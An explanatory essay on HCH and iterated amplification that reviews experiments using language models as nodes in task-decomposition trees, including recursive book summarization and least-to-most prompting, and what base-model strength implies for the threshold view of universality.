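# Language models as the nodes of recursive task decomposition, and what the results imply for HCH

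## HCH, and why language models are used to test it

HCH is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, has to answer a question with the help of a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answers that Hugh would give if he had the machine to consult. So Hugh can put questions to a copy of himself, who can put questions to further copies, without end. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who devised the scheme, first published it in January 2016 and reposted it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He offered it as a precise stand-in for a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what they would conclude after thinking for as long as they liked.

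Alignment researchers took an interest in HCH because developers train many AI systems on human judgments of what is good, and this method fails on tasks that no single person can judge, such as setting economic policy. HCH offers a standard for such tasks that is built entirely from one person's judgment, applied many times.

Nobody can build HCH as Christiano defined it, with unlimited copies of Hugh and instant answers. Since 2021, researchers have instead built small, finite trees of the same shape with a language model in place of Hugh. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue text a user supplies. The base node is the single human or model that does one piece of the work, and its base strength is how well it does alone. How capable Hugh has to be for HCH to be useful depends on whether a stronger base node lets the whole system reach answers it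 could not reach before, or lets it reach the same answers with less work.

### One question, two levels down

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. Hugh breaks the question into smaller ones instead of making a snap judgment. He asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each, and sends each question to a different copy of himself.

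The copy who receives the question about cost sees little else. The question is still too large for him, so he splits it into three: how much more one design costs to build, how much more the other costs to maintain each year, and how the city should weigh money spent now against money spent later. Three more copies can each answer one of these by looking at comparable projects, so the splitting stops there. The Hugh who gives the final answer is called the root, and the copies who answer without splitting further are called leaves. The depth is the number of levels of splitting between root and leaves, which here is two.

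The answers then pass back up the tree. Suppose one leaf reports that design A costs 400 million more to build, another reports that design B costs 30 million a year more to maintain, and a third advises counting twenty years at face value. The cost copy multiplies to get 600 million, subtracts 400 million and reports that A is cheaper by 200 million. The root considers this alongside the answers on usefulness and risk and chooses, which takes value judgments as well as arithmetic. No copy has held the whole problem in his head. But if the maintenance leaf had wrongly reported 15 million a year, the cost copy would have done his arithmetic correctly and told the root that B is cheaper, and the root would have had no reason to doubt him.

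A tree like this ends only if the questions get smaller. Vaniver, a commenter on the 2018 post, pointed out that a Hugh who passes his question on unchanged creates an infinite tower of Hughs who never do any work. Christiano agreed with another commenter that in such cases the definition does not determine a single answer, and that ruling out the bad answers takes extra work.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, the plain tree, copies only ask and answer questions. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and read and write a shared memory. Zhu notes that Christiano came to mean the strong version by "HCH", while most other people meant the weak one.

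### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

HCH only defines a target. Iterated amplification, the method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed, trains a real model towards something like it. A human expert, H, works with a model, X, which initially gives random answers. H receives a question and writes a subquestion, and X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H composes an answer to the original question. The system made up of H and the copies of X is written Amplify^H(X). X then trains on the finished pairs of question and answer until it can give such answers directly, without subquestions. H then repeats the process with the improved X.

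In the early rounds, X learns only what H can do unaided. H can then give X simple questions and use the answers to solve slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. Each round in effect adds a level to a tree of Hs, and if every round succeeds, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of Hs. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives the simplest form of the loop, in which a model M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M), a human answering questions with access to M.

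The whole method depends on the assumption that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The collaboration can be very inefficient: Christiano and colleagues count it as a success if ten copies do 10% better than one, because the next round starts from the improved model. The 2018 experiments could not show that people can do this, because a hand-written program took the human's place and the tasks were toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Christiano and colleagues said that such experiments give no evidence on whether humans can split up interesting real tasks.

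Ought, a research organisation, made that question its programme under the name factored cognition. Its online primer, *Factored Cognition*, defines this as breaking down sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The tasks must be independent enough that the copy who estimates maintenance can work without knowing what the copy on construction found. Plenty of work is hard to divide this way. For example, a novelist cannot easily write chapter nine without having seen chapter eight. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which used the method with language models, still described how far natural tasks can be decomposed as an open question.

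### The threshold view

Even if real tasks can be split into subtasks, Hugh might be too limited for the tree to solve them. Christiano discussed this as the question of universality. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he wrote that the prospects of iterated amplification seem to depend on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

In Zhu's guide, a reasoner is universal if, by reflecting for long enough, it can carry out any procedure that a computer could. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks chimpanzees are not universal and that most humans past some threshold of intelligence are. On this threshold view, extra thinking can make up for lesser ability once a reasoner is above the threshold, so in HCH a large enough number of nodes can compensate for a weaker node.

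Zhu supports it with a chain of estimates. Someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could perhaps prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Someone at 160 would need 100 years to make the progress that the person at 180 makes in one, and the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. By these estimates, someone with an IQ of 120 would take two billion years to prove the theorem.

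The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the exchange rate. Zhu offers the figures as plausible, without measuring them. If the less able person at any rung could not do the abler person's work in any amount of time, the product is infinite and the conclusion fails. The people in the example also think continuously for centuries, whereas a copy of Hugh may have an hour or a day. Zhu replies that a copy can write down its partial progress and ask another copy to continue.

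How much gets lost when one person hands work to another is hard to judge. A commenter on the HCH post, cousin_it, asked what a tree could do if each person had one day and ten questions to ask, and the tree had ten levels. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or some three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could pass one another pointers (short references that stand for more material than fits in a message), and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter answered that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. That seems to me the crux of the exchange. If no single node has time to understand the theory, the understanding has to exist in the messages between nodes, and nobody has shown that it can.

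Christiano has raised doubts of his own. In *Universality and security amplification* he considers a translator who has absorbed French from thousands of examples and can use that knowledge only by translating whole sentences. Split the sentence among many copies, none of whom sees all of it, and the quality falls. Split further, and the system may end up with nothing better to offer than advice to consult a dictionary. He proposes to go on splitting anyway and to accept the loss, and he grants that such a group will never solve some problems for want of knowledge, including problems that individual people can solve. The threshold view is therefore a claim about reasoning, and it leaves missing facts to be looked up. Whether enough copies of so limited a person would become arbitrarily capable or, in his words, "get stuck" he leaves open. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's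 capability amplification proposal*, doubted that any concrete version of the scheme works.)

The threshold view predicts that, above the threshold, a stronger node only saves labour. In Zhu's chain, for example, both people prove the same theorem, but the weaker one takes a million times as long. Below the threshold, no number of copies helps. On the rival view there is no threshold, and every gain in base strength brings new answers within reach. An experimenter can try to tell these views apart by adding more copies of the weaker node. If the results climb towards those of the stronger node, the stronger node was only saving labour. If they level off, the weaker node has probably hit a ceiling. But in any experiment with a realistic budget, an answer that takes a million times more work looks just like one that is out of reach.

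### A language model in Hugh's chair

People are hard to use as subjects in this experiment because they remember earlier questions, get tired, and differ from one another. Researchers can run one language model a thousand times, and every run starts from the same state with no memory of the others, which is close to what the definition of HCH requires. Each copy sees only the subtask that the system passes to it. Developers also release models of different strengths, in several sizes and successive generations, so a researcher can swap the base node and leave the rest of the tree unchanged. No one can vary a person's ability this way. Zhu advises readers to picture a well-behaved AI assistant in each box of HCH rather than a human, though how closely a model's limits resemble a person's is a separate question.

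Three terms from work with language models recur in these experiments. A prompt is the text a model receives as input, including its instructions. The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, so a task that exceeds it has to be split even if it is easy. In chain of thought, one model writes out its reasoning in a single text before it answers.

Chain of thought also breaks a problem into steps, but each step is visible to the next. In a tree, most nodes don't have access to most of the work. A fair test therefore compares the tree with the same model using chain of thought in one text, and with a single-pass baseline, in which the same model gets the whole task at once.

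A node may have any of four jobs. Splitting means breaking up a task, as Hugh did with the transit question. Answering means solving a piece directly, as the leaves did. Combining means merging results, as the cost copy did when he turned three reports into one figure. Checking means judging whether a result is right, which nobody in the example did. Wu and colleagues describe two operations, Decompose and Respond, which cover the first three jobs, and they call a response Compose when it draws on the answers to subtasks. It helps to distinguish the jobs because a model may be good at one and poor at another, and because ordinary code can sometimes do the splitting, in which case the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have done it.

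### Compounding error

Long chains of work suffer from compounding error, even when each step is easy. If a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the rest, and nobody catches mistakes, then all the steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 37% for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Errors compound in trees too. As Christiano and colleagues explain, a question at one depth is answered correctly only if the model has correctly answered several questions at the depth below.

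The formula is a simplification in both directions. Some tasks can succeed despite a wrong step (a summary with one bad detail can still be acceptable), and nodes can check one another, or several copies can vote on each step. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy may confirm the first one's error.

Compounding also makes it harder to judge a base model's strength from its results. If p rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The stronger model then seems to solve problems that the weaker one cannot, even though the weaker one can do every step and just makes mistakes too often. Repetition and checking may be able to fix those mistakes with more computation. Repetition doesn't help with a step that the weaker model gets wrong every time. If Hugh has no idea how to weigh present costs against future ones, every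 copy of him will fail at that part of the transit question on each attempt, unless one of them can split it into questions that Hugh does understand.

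## Summarizing whole books from summaries of their parts (2021)

In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, put a language model at every node of a tree and had it summarize whole novels. Earlier experiments with task decomposition had used toy problems or split the task only once. The team chose books because people need so long to judge a book summary. A labeler (a paid worker who writes and rates text for training) needed over 12 hours on average to read one book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one small summarizing task takes. If the tree worked, people could train a model on the whole task while judging only pieces of it.

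### The tree

The nodes were built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its context window held 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or about 1,500 words. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, so no single copy of the model could read a whole book at once.

A short program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible, which gave about 200 leaves for an average book. GPT-3 summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarized each group. That left about 20 summaries, which the program joined in groups of up to eight for the model to summarize again. This continued until one summary remained, usually three levels above the leaves. The final summary could have at most 384 tokens, about a third of one percent of the length of an average book.

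A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to follow without knowing what came before, so the program also placed summaries of earlier passages in front of each one, as many as would fit. For example, a leaf covering pages 5 and 6 came with the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The nodes were therefore less independent than the copies in HCH, and a mistake in an early summary could spread to later leaves as well as up to the root.

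GPT-3 summarized passages at the leaves and combined the summaries at the nodes above, while a program did the splitting, so the experiment tests only those two tasks. Systems in which the model chooses the split came later. The program's split was crude because every node got the same instruction to summarize, whatever the root might need. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to every node's prompt, and each node either answered it or summarized the relevant text. By their own grading, the trees then answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, while the ordinary summaries contained the answers to only 10. A leaf that doesn't have the question can drop the detail that answers it. HCH passes questions down the tree, so its nodes would have information that the nodes in the main experiment lacked.

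### Training one node at a time

The model first learned to imitate demonstrations, in which a labeler read the input to one node and wrote a summary. The model then wrote pairs of summaries of the same input, and a labeler picked the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning adjusted the summarizer to score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Comparisons took labelers less than a third as long as demonstrations. On the opening leaves of books, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and about 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

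For each node above the leaves, the best model available at the time produced the input by running the tree below that node. Labelers judged the node's summary only against this input, so someone rating the root saw a page of summaries and not the book itself.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to have the labeler and the model judge each summary against the passage of the book it covers, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and returning to the text when these were confusing or contradicted one another. They decided against this because GPT-3's context window was too small, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder. Judging each summary against its input alone kept judgments quick, but a node could get the highest rating for accurately summarizing a mistake in its input. Rewards also did not pass between nodes, so a leaf was not corrected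 when its summary misled its parent.

The method is a version of iterated amplification in which the task is split in a fixed way and training starts from the leaves. Wu and colleagues omitted the last step, which would have been to train a single model to go straight from book to summary.

### Forty books from 2020

The main test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. GPT-3 could not have seen these in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were significantly better on average. Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters and credited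 one person's actions to another. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Wu and colleagues ran the same tree with a smaller GPT-3 of 6 billion parameters. In the full-book ratings, reinforcement learning improved clearly on imitation alone at 175 billion parameters, and by less at 6 billion. Two older datasets, BookSum and NarrativeQA, allow a direct comparison of the two sizes. BookSum pairs books with summaries from study guides. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, and BERTScore measures how close the two are in meaning. For NarrativeQA, a separate model answered questions about a story using only the tree's summaries, and ROUGE-L compares its answers with the reference answers. The last column of the table shows a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the "first subtree", the opening leaves of a book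 and the one node that merges them.

| Measure | 6 billion, whole tree | 175 billion, whole tree | 175 billion, first subtree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookSum, ROUGE-1 | 36.79 | 41.51 | 43.19 |
| BookSum, BERTScore | 0.125 | 0.182 | 0.178 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 17.01 | 21.03 | 21.55 |

The larger model did better throughout. On ROUGE-1, the smaller one scored below the 39.46 of T5, an earlier 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on BookSum.

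Some of that lead may come from memory. BookSum consists of famous books, and Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3 had trained on some of them. When they gave the tree a Harry Potter text with many of the characters renamed, the summary still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Before any training on summaries, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 also beat the best known results on NarrativeQA without being given a summary, on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it fell just short. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The language models acting as judges usually preferred the full-text summaries, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others they preferred the summaries from memory in many of the set-ups.

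The comparison also doesn't test whether extra labour would bring the 6-billion-parameter model's results closer to the larger model's, which is the question the threshold view depends on. Both models used the same tree and made one attempt at each node. Nobody gave the smaller model several tries per passage or extra nodes to check its work. The larger model did better with equal labour, as both the threshold view and its rival predict.

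### Why the whole scored below its parts

Full-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single kind of node. This is to be expected, because labelers judged each node's summary against that node's input and not against the whole book. Suppose every node keeps 90% of what matters in its input and garbles or drops the rest. A fact from the book passes through four summaries on its way to the root, so about 66% of the facts survive (0.9⁴), although a labeler at any one node sees 90% kept. Only someone who has read the book can see the total loss, and only the final test used such people.

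Compounding error of this kind shrinks as the base node gets stronger, but splitting the book causes other losses. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which a growing love or resentment is implied by small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The summary of the whole book then misses the theme, even though every leaf summary is done correctly.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) puts this distinction into a formula. The share of the ideal score that a divided system keeps is ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model. The first factor, ρ_task, is the share that the best possible combiner would reach with perfect notes on every chunk. ρ_agg accounts for the further loss when the actual combiner works from those perfect notes, and ρ_model for the loss when the actual, imperfect notes replace them. A better base node can raise ρ_agg and ρ_model,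 but if ρ_task is low, the system stays below the ideal score however good the model is.

In practice it can be hard to tell which factor caused an error. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The leaf had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues attribute this error to the decomposition. But they had told labelers to mark a reader's uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", so a more careful leaf could have flagged the doubt for the node above, which had the surrounding summaries. At least part of the error therefore comes from the base node. The fading love story is a better example of a limit that better nodes would not remove, as long as the instruction is only to summarize.

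### Training on one corner of the tree

Wu and colleagues also found that a model trained on the first subtree alone summarized whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree. On BookSum and NarrativeQA, the first-subtree model scored slightly higher on most measures.

They had started with the first subtree because training changes the summaries the model writes, and these are the inputs to the nodes above. A node high in the tree therefore always works on text unlike its training data. This effect, which they call auto-induced distributional shift, gets worse further into the book and higher up the tree. Training on upper nodes makes little sense until the lower ones produce decent summaries, so the team trained on the opening leaves first, then on the first subtree, and only then on the whole tree.

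One explanation for the result is that combining summaries takes the same skill at every level. Each node turns a stretch of text into a shorter one in the same format, so what the model learns from its first merge carries over to higher merges. That would be good news for HCH, where nobody trains Hugh separately for each level.

The other explanation is that training higher up the tree went wrong. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the feedback got noisier towards the root. Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree training were leaves, although leaves make up most of the tree. The best full-tree model had lost quality at the lower levels and gained some higher up. A later full-tree model got worse at every level. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for this and could not rule out a bug or chance, and they had tuned the large models little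 because of the cost. I put more weight on the training explanation than on the first one, since the team saw several of these problems directly. If it is right, the experiment shows that extra training near the root did not help in this set-up, but leaves open whether it could. The team also noticed, but did not systematically measure, that more training on the leaves generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

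### Stronger models in the same tree

By 2023 developers had models good enough to run the tree on instructions alone, without special training. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 recent books, averaging 190,000 tokens, for which they could find no summaries online. They compared merging, which is the tree of Wu and colleagues run with prompts alone, with updating, in which the model reads the book chunk by chunk and revises a running summary. Updating gives each node more to do, because it has to decide what to add, what to drop and when to restructure.

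Their score is the percentage of sentences in a summary in which GPT-4 finds none of eight kinds of coherence error, such as a character who appears without explanation or an event without a cause. Human annotators agreed with 78% of the errors GPT-4 flagged, about the same rate as for errors that other humans flagged. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the scores were as follows.

| Base model | Merging | Updating |
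|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4 | failed |

The strength of the base model matters for both methods, but much more for updating. GPT-4 leads Mixtral by 7.6 points when merging and by 18 when updating, and Llama 2 could not do the updating at all and copied text from the book until it ran out of room. A weaker model can be enough when each node has a simpler job, which is the hope behind HCH. However, human readers found GPT-4's updated summaries more detailed than its merged ones in 83% of pairs, and they preferred the merged ones overall by only 54% to 44%.

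This score measures coherence, and a coherent summary can still be false. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, asked people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure to check every claim in its machine-written summaries, 3,158 claims about 26 books. Every model used the merging method. With 2,048-token chunks, readers rated 69% of Mixtral's claims faithful, 72% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 78% of GPT-4's. Claude 3 Opus reached 91%, but its 180,000-token chunks were longer than most of the books, so it usually had little or nothing to merge. Chunk size alone doesn't explain its lead, since GPT-4 Turbo, with 100,000-token chunks, did no better than GPT-4 with small ones.

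The errors resemble those of 2021. Most of the false claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship, and refuting half of them took indirect reasoning over the story. This makes it hard to delegate checking to a model. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a whole book and one claim to verify, it scored 58 out of 100 at identifying false claims, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in summaries of novels, also requires comparing distant chapters. A checking node that sees only one chunk would miss many such errors, however capable the model.

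### Merging against reading in one pass

In 2021, a tree was the only way to summarize a whole novel with GPT-3. Later models can read most novels whole, so researchers could compare the tree with a single-pass baseline. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) made this comparison with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. It used 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens. The models could read at most 128,000 tokens at once, so the single pass left out the endings of the longest books. The main score compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's plot summary.

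In a single pass, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.2 and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 35.2. In the tree, they scored 37.8 and 42.2. Many calls to the small model therefore beat one call to a model nearly nine times its size, as one would hope on the threshold view. But the tree helped the large model more, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 4.4. This suggests that the tree adds to the base model's strength but doesn't replace it.

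The tree also introduced errors. Merging lowered the small model's score on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a summary agrees with the book, from 60.7 to 55.8, while the large model's score stayed at about 58. Compounding error would produce this pattern if the weaker model makes more mistakes for later merges to build on, but two models and one automatic measure are weak evidence.

Ou and Lapata then passed key sentences from the original text up the tree along with the summaries, which is close to the arrangement that Wu and colleagues had set aside. The main scores rose to 39.2 and 45.6. In a hand check of a single book, 73% of the claims in the large model's summary were correct with these sentences, compared with 59% without them and 60% for the single pass. When the sentences replaced the summaries, 49% were correct. Ou and Lapata suggest that extracted sentences may be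 incoherent once merged and so may confuse the model.

Xu and colleagues offer a reason why a tree of weak nodes can outperform a strong model working alone. They assume that the strong model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the length of the text, and that the tree's loss per chunk stays below some fixed bound. The tree's total loss then grows at most in proportion to length, so beyond some length it must be lower than the strong model's. This conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption, which is a claim about particular models. For a model that reads long texts more reliably, the crossover comes at a greater length, perhaps longer than any novel.

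In tests on 128,000-token texts with models from 2024, splitting the text into chunks beat reading it in a single pass on summarization, question answering and finding the number at a given rank in a long list. Smaller models reading chunks often beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. Splitting did worse on a task that required inferences about characters from long dialogue scripts, because the evidence was scattered across the chunks. In these tests, the tree makes up for a model's limited ability to read long texts, which is narrower than making up for limited understanding.

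The wording of the subtasks mattered too. To find the second-smallest number in a list, the worker on each chunk has to return its two smallest numbers. Prompts that a model planned with such requirements in mind clearly beat prompts that simply told each worker to solve its own piece. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) also improved results without further training. Its pipeline rewrites dialogue as description and then summarizes in stages, and it raised BERTScore by up to 30% on books, films and television scripts.

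A stronger base model does not score higher in every such test. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scored summaries by whether a model could answer questions from them. Using Llama 3.1 8B to merge summaries did about as well as using GPT-4o-mini (22.4 and 22.5 on ROUGE-1). But each summary was limited to 300 tokens regardless of the book's length, and the books were old enough that the answering model may already have known them, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the two merging models.

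## Least-to-most prompting and the compositionality gap (2022)

In the book experiments, a program split the task. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model do the splitting. It breaks a problem into easier subproblems and solves them in order, ending with the original problem. The method needs no training, only a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to follow.

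### Splitting first, then solving in order

In the splitting stage, the model receives worked examples of how to break up a problem, followed by the new problem, and returns a list of subproblems. The system then calls the model once for each subproblem. Each prompt contains worked solutions, the earlier subproblems with their answers, and the next subproblem. The last subproblem is the original problem itself.

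The simplest task in the paper is to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "worm, jackson, widow, car" gives "mnwr". In the splitting stage the model writes out growing sublists: "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then the whole list. In the solving stage it first finds "mn" for the two-word list. The next prompt includes that result, so the model only has to add the last letter of "widow" to get "mnw". One more call adds the "r". The prompt needs just two worked solutions, one for a two-word list and one for the step that adds a word.

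With chain of thought, the model lists the last letter of each word and then joins them all at once. Zhou and colleagues print five failed answers from code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In all five, the model listed the letters correctly but joined them incorrectly. For example, it listed g, s, d, c, s, d, y and e, and then wrote "gsdcsyde".

On lists of four words, least-to-most prompting got 94.0% right and chain of thought got 84.2%. On lists of twelve words, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%. Giving chain of thought eight worked examples instead of two raised its twelve-word score only to 38.4%, so longer prompts did not explain the difference.

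These scores fit the formula for compounding error well. A list of n words takes n − 1 joins. If joins succeed or fail independently, least-to-most prompting's 94.0% accuracy at four words implies that each join succeeds about 98% of the time, and its 74.0% at twelve words implies about 97%. The same calculation for chain of thought gives about 94% per join at four words and 90% at twelve. Splitting the task therefore kept each step about equally hard as the list grew, while each letter became harder to place in a single text. Accuracy still fell with length under both methods because no node checked the joins. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failures at twelve words and found a dropped or added letter in 19.

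The calls form a chain, and each has access to all the earlier answers, which a copy of Hugh would not have. Least-to-most prompting therefore tests whether small steps help, but provides little evidence about whether a model can do those steps in isolation.

### The same method on three base models

Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to code-davinci-002, its predecessor code-davinci-001, and text-davinci-002, a model from the same family. The comparison shows what happens when only the base node changes.

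One of the tests was SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. In the benchmark's length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. The command "look around right thrice and walk" means turning right and looking four times, doing all of that three times, and then walking, which makes 25 actions. Least-to-most prompting breaks this command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The prompts contained 8 examples of breaking down commands and 14 examples of translating them. The chain-of-thought prompt had only the translation examples.

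The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last-letter columns are for lists of twelve words, with four worked examples in the prompt. The scores for text-davinci-002 come from samples of 100 cases.

| Base model | SCAN, chain of thought | SCAN, least-to-most | Last-letter, chain of thought | Last-letter, least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 16.2 | 99.7 | 37.4 | 76.6 |
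| text-davinci-002 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| code-davinci-001 | 0.0 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On SCAN, splitting the task raised the accuracy of all three models without changing their ranking. The weakest model scored 60.7% using many calls on the split task, while the strongest scored 16.2% in one call without splitting. Ou and Lapata also found that many calls to a weak model beat one call to a strong model when merging book summaries.

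The last-letter task gave the opposite result. On twelve-word lists, splitting raised code-davinci-001's accuracy only from 0% to 0.1%, far below what code-davinci-002 achieved without splitting. With splitting, the older model got only 19.6% of four-word lists right, which implies that each join succeeded about 58% of the time. At that rate, all eleven joins in a twelve-word list would succeed about 0.3% of the time, close to the measured 0.1%. So the older model was already unreliable at a single join, and its errors compounded with length rather than appearing suddenly at twelve words.

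Repeated attempts at each join could have made up for the weaker node only if its mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. Zhou and colleagues do not report repeated attempts, so the experiment doesn't show whether more attempts would have been enough.

On SCAN, all 13 failures by code-davinci-002 came from translating, not splitting. In a sample of 20 failures by code-davinci-001, seven involved a bad split. When splitting "run around left twice", for example, the older model skipped the intermediate step "run around left" and ended up with two repetitions instead of eight. It also made mistakes when copying its own earlier results, which the other two models did not do in the failures examined. The weaker base node was therefore worse at several jobs, although the worked examples had shown it how to do each one.

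### Who supplies the split?

SCAN commands and word lists are easy to split because the right way to split them is always the same. Word problems are harder. GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems, was a standard test of reasoning in 2022. Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) report in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 15.6% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 46.9% with chain of thought.

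For this test, Zhou and colleagues used a single worked example, in which Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more. It asks how many Anna has, then how many they have together. The model wrote the subquestions and their solutions in one output. With code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompting scored 62.39% and chain of thought scored 60.87%. Least-to-most prompting had a larger lead on problems that need at least five steps, 45.23% to 39.07%, but was slightly behind on two-step problems.

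This small gain disappeared when Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts, with several examples from GSM8K's own training problems. Chain of thought then scored 68.61% and least-to-most prompting 68.01%. In an earlier version of the chain-of-thought prompt, one of the four worked examples stopped a step short and gave the wrong answer. With that mistake, chain of thought scored 62.77%, and least-to-most prompting would have seemed to lead by five points. Correcting one line of one example raised the score almost four times as much as splitting the problems had.

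Zhou and colleagues also found that when a person wrote the decomposition by hand, the model could eventually solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. This matters more for HCH than the scores because, taken at face value, it implies that the model could solve all the subproblems and lacked only the ability to find them.

This result calls for caution because Zhou and colleagues don't report how many problems they tried or how many attempts each one took. A person who writes a split after seeing the model fail can also put most of the solution into it. In one of their worked examples, Pam is half Rena's age, and in ten years Rena will be five years older than Pam. The split is to ask first how much older Rena is than Pam now. Anyone who thinks of that question has already seen that the difference in ages never changes, which is the only hard idea in the problem, and the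 rest is arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues similarly write that, in their experience, a person who has broken a problem into subproblems they can solve has essentially solved it.

If that is right, handing a hard problem to a tree does not remove the need for a capable node. It moves the need to wherever the splitting happens, and in HCH that is Hugh himself. He could ask a copy how to split the problem, but the copy is no cleverer than he is, so this helps only if the question of how to split is itself easier to break up than the original problem. Nothing in the GSM8K results shows that it is. (Later experiments go further into this by giving splitting and answering to different models.)

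Sometimes the bottleneck is answering the subquestions rather than splitting the question. DROP is a reading test that often requires working out a number from a passage. Least-to-most prompting beat chain of thought on it by 82.45% to 74.77% on passages about general subjects and by 73.42% to 59.56% on football reports. Zhou and colleagues attributed the larger gains to how easily most DROP questions split. Of 20 failures they examined, 13 came from a wrong answer to a sensible subquestion and four from a bad split. In the other three, the benchmark's own answer was wrong.

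In one of the bad splits, the model was asked how many cities a French commander laid waste to on his way to Constantinople, and its only subquestion was the same question with the words in a different order. Vaniver's Hugh does much the same in HCH when he passes his question on unchanged. Here the repetition wasted only one call, because the method allows only one level of splitting.

### Measuring the compositionality gap

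*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a model loses by answering in one go, using questions that require two facts. To answer "When was the singer of Heartbreak Hotel born?", for example, one has to know that Elvis Presley sang it and that he was born in 1935. Researchers call each fact a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

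To measure the gap, the researchers asked the model the full question and a separate question for each of its two hops. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which the model got the full question wrong, out of those in which it got both hops right. For example, if a model answers both hops correctly in 60 cases out of 100, and the full question in 36 of those 60, the gap is 24 out of 60, or 40%.

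If a decomposed system splits each question correctly and has one node answer the first hop and another answer the second, it should answer all 60. The gap is therefore the most that perfect splitting could add on questions whose sub-questions the model can already answer.

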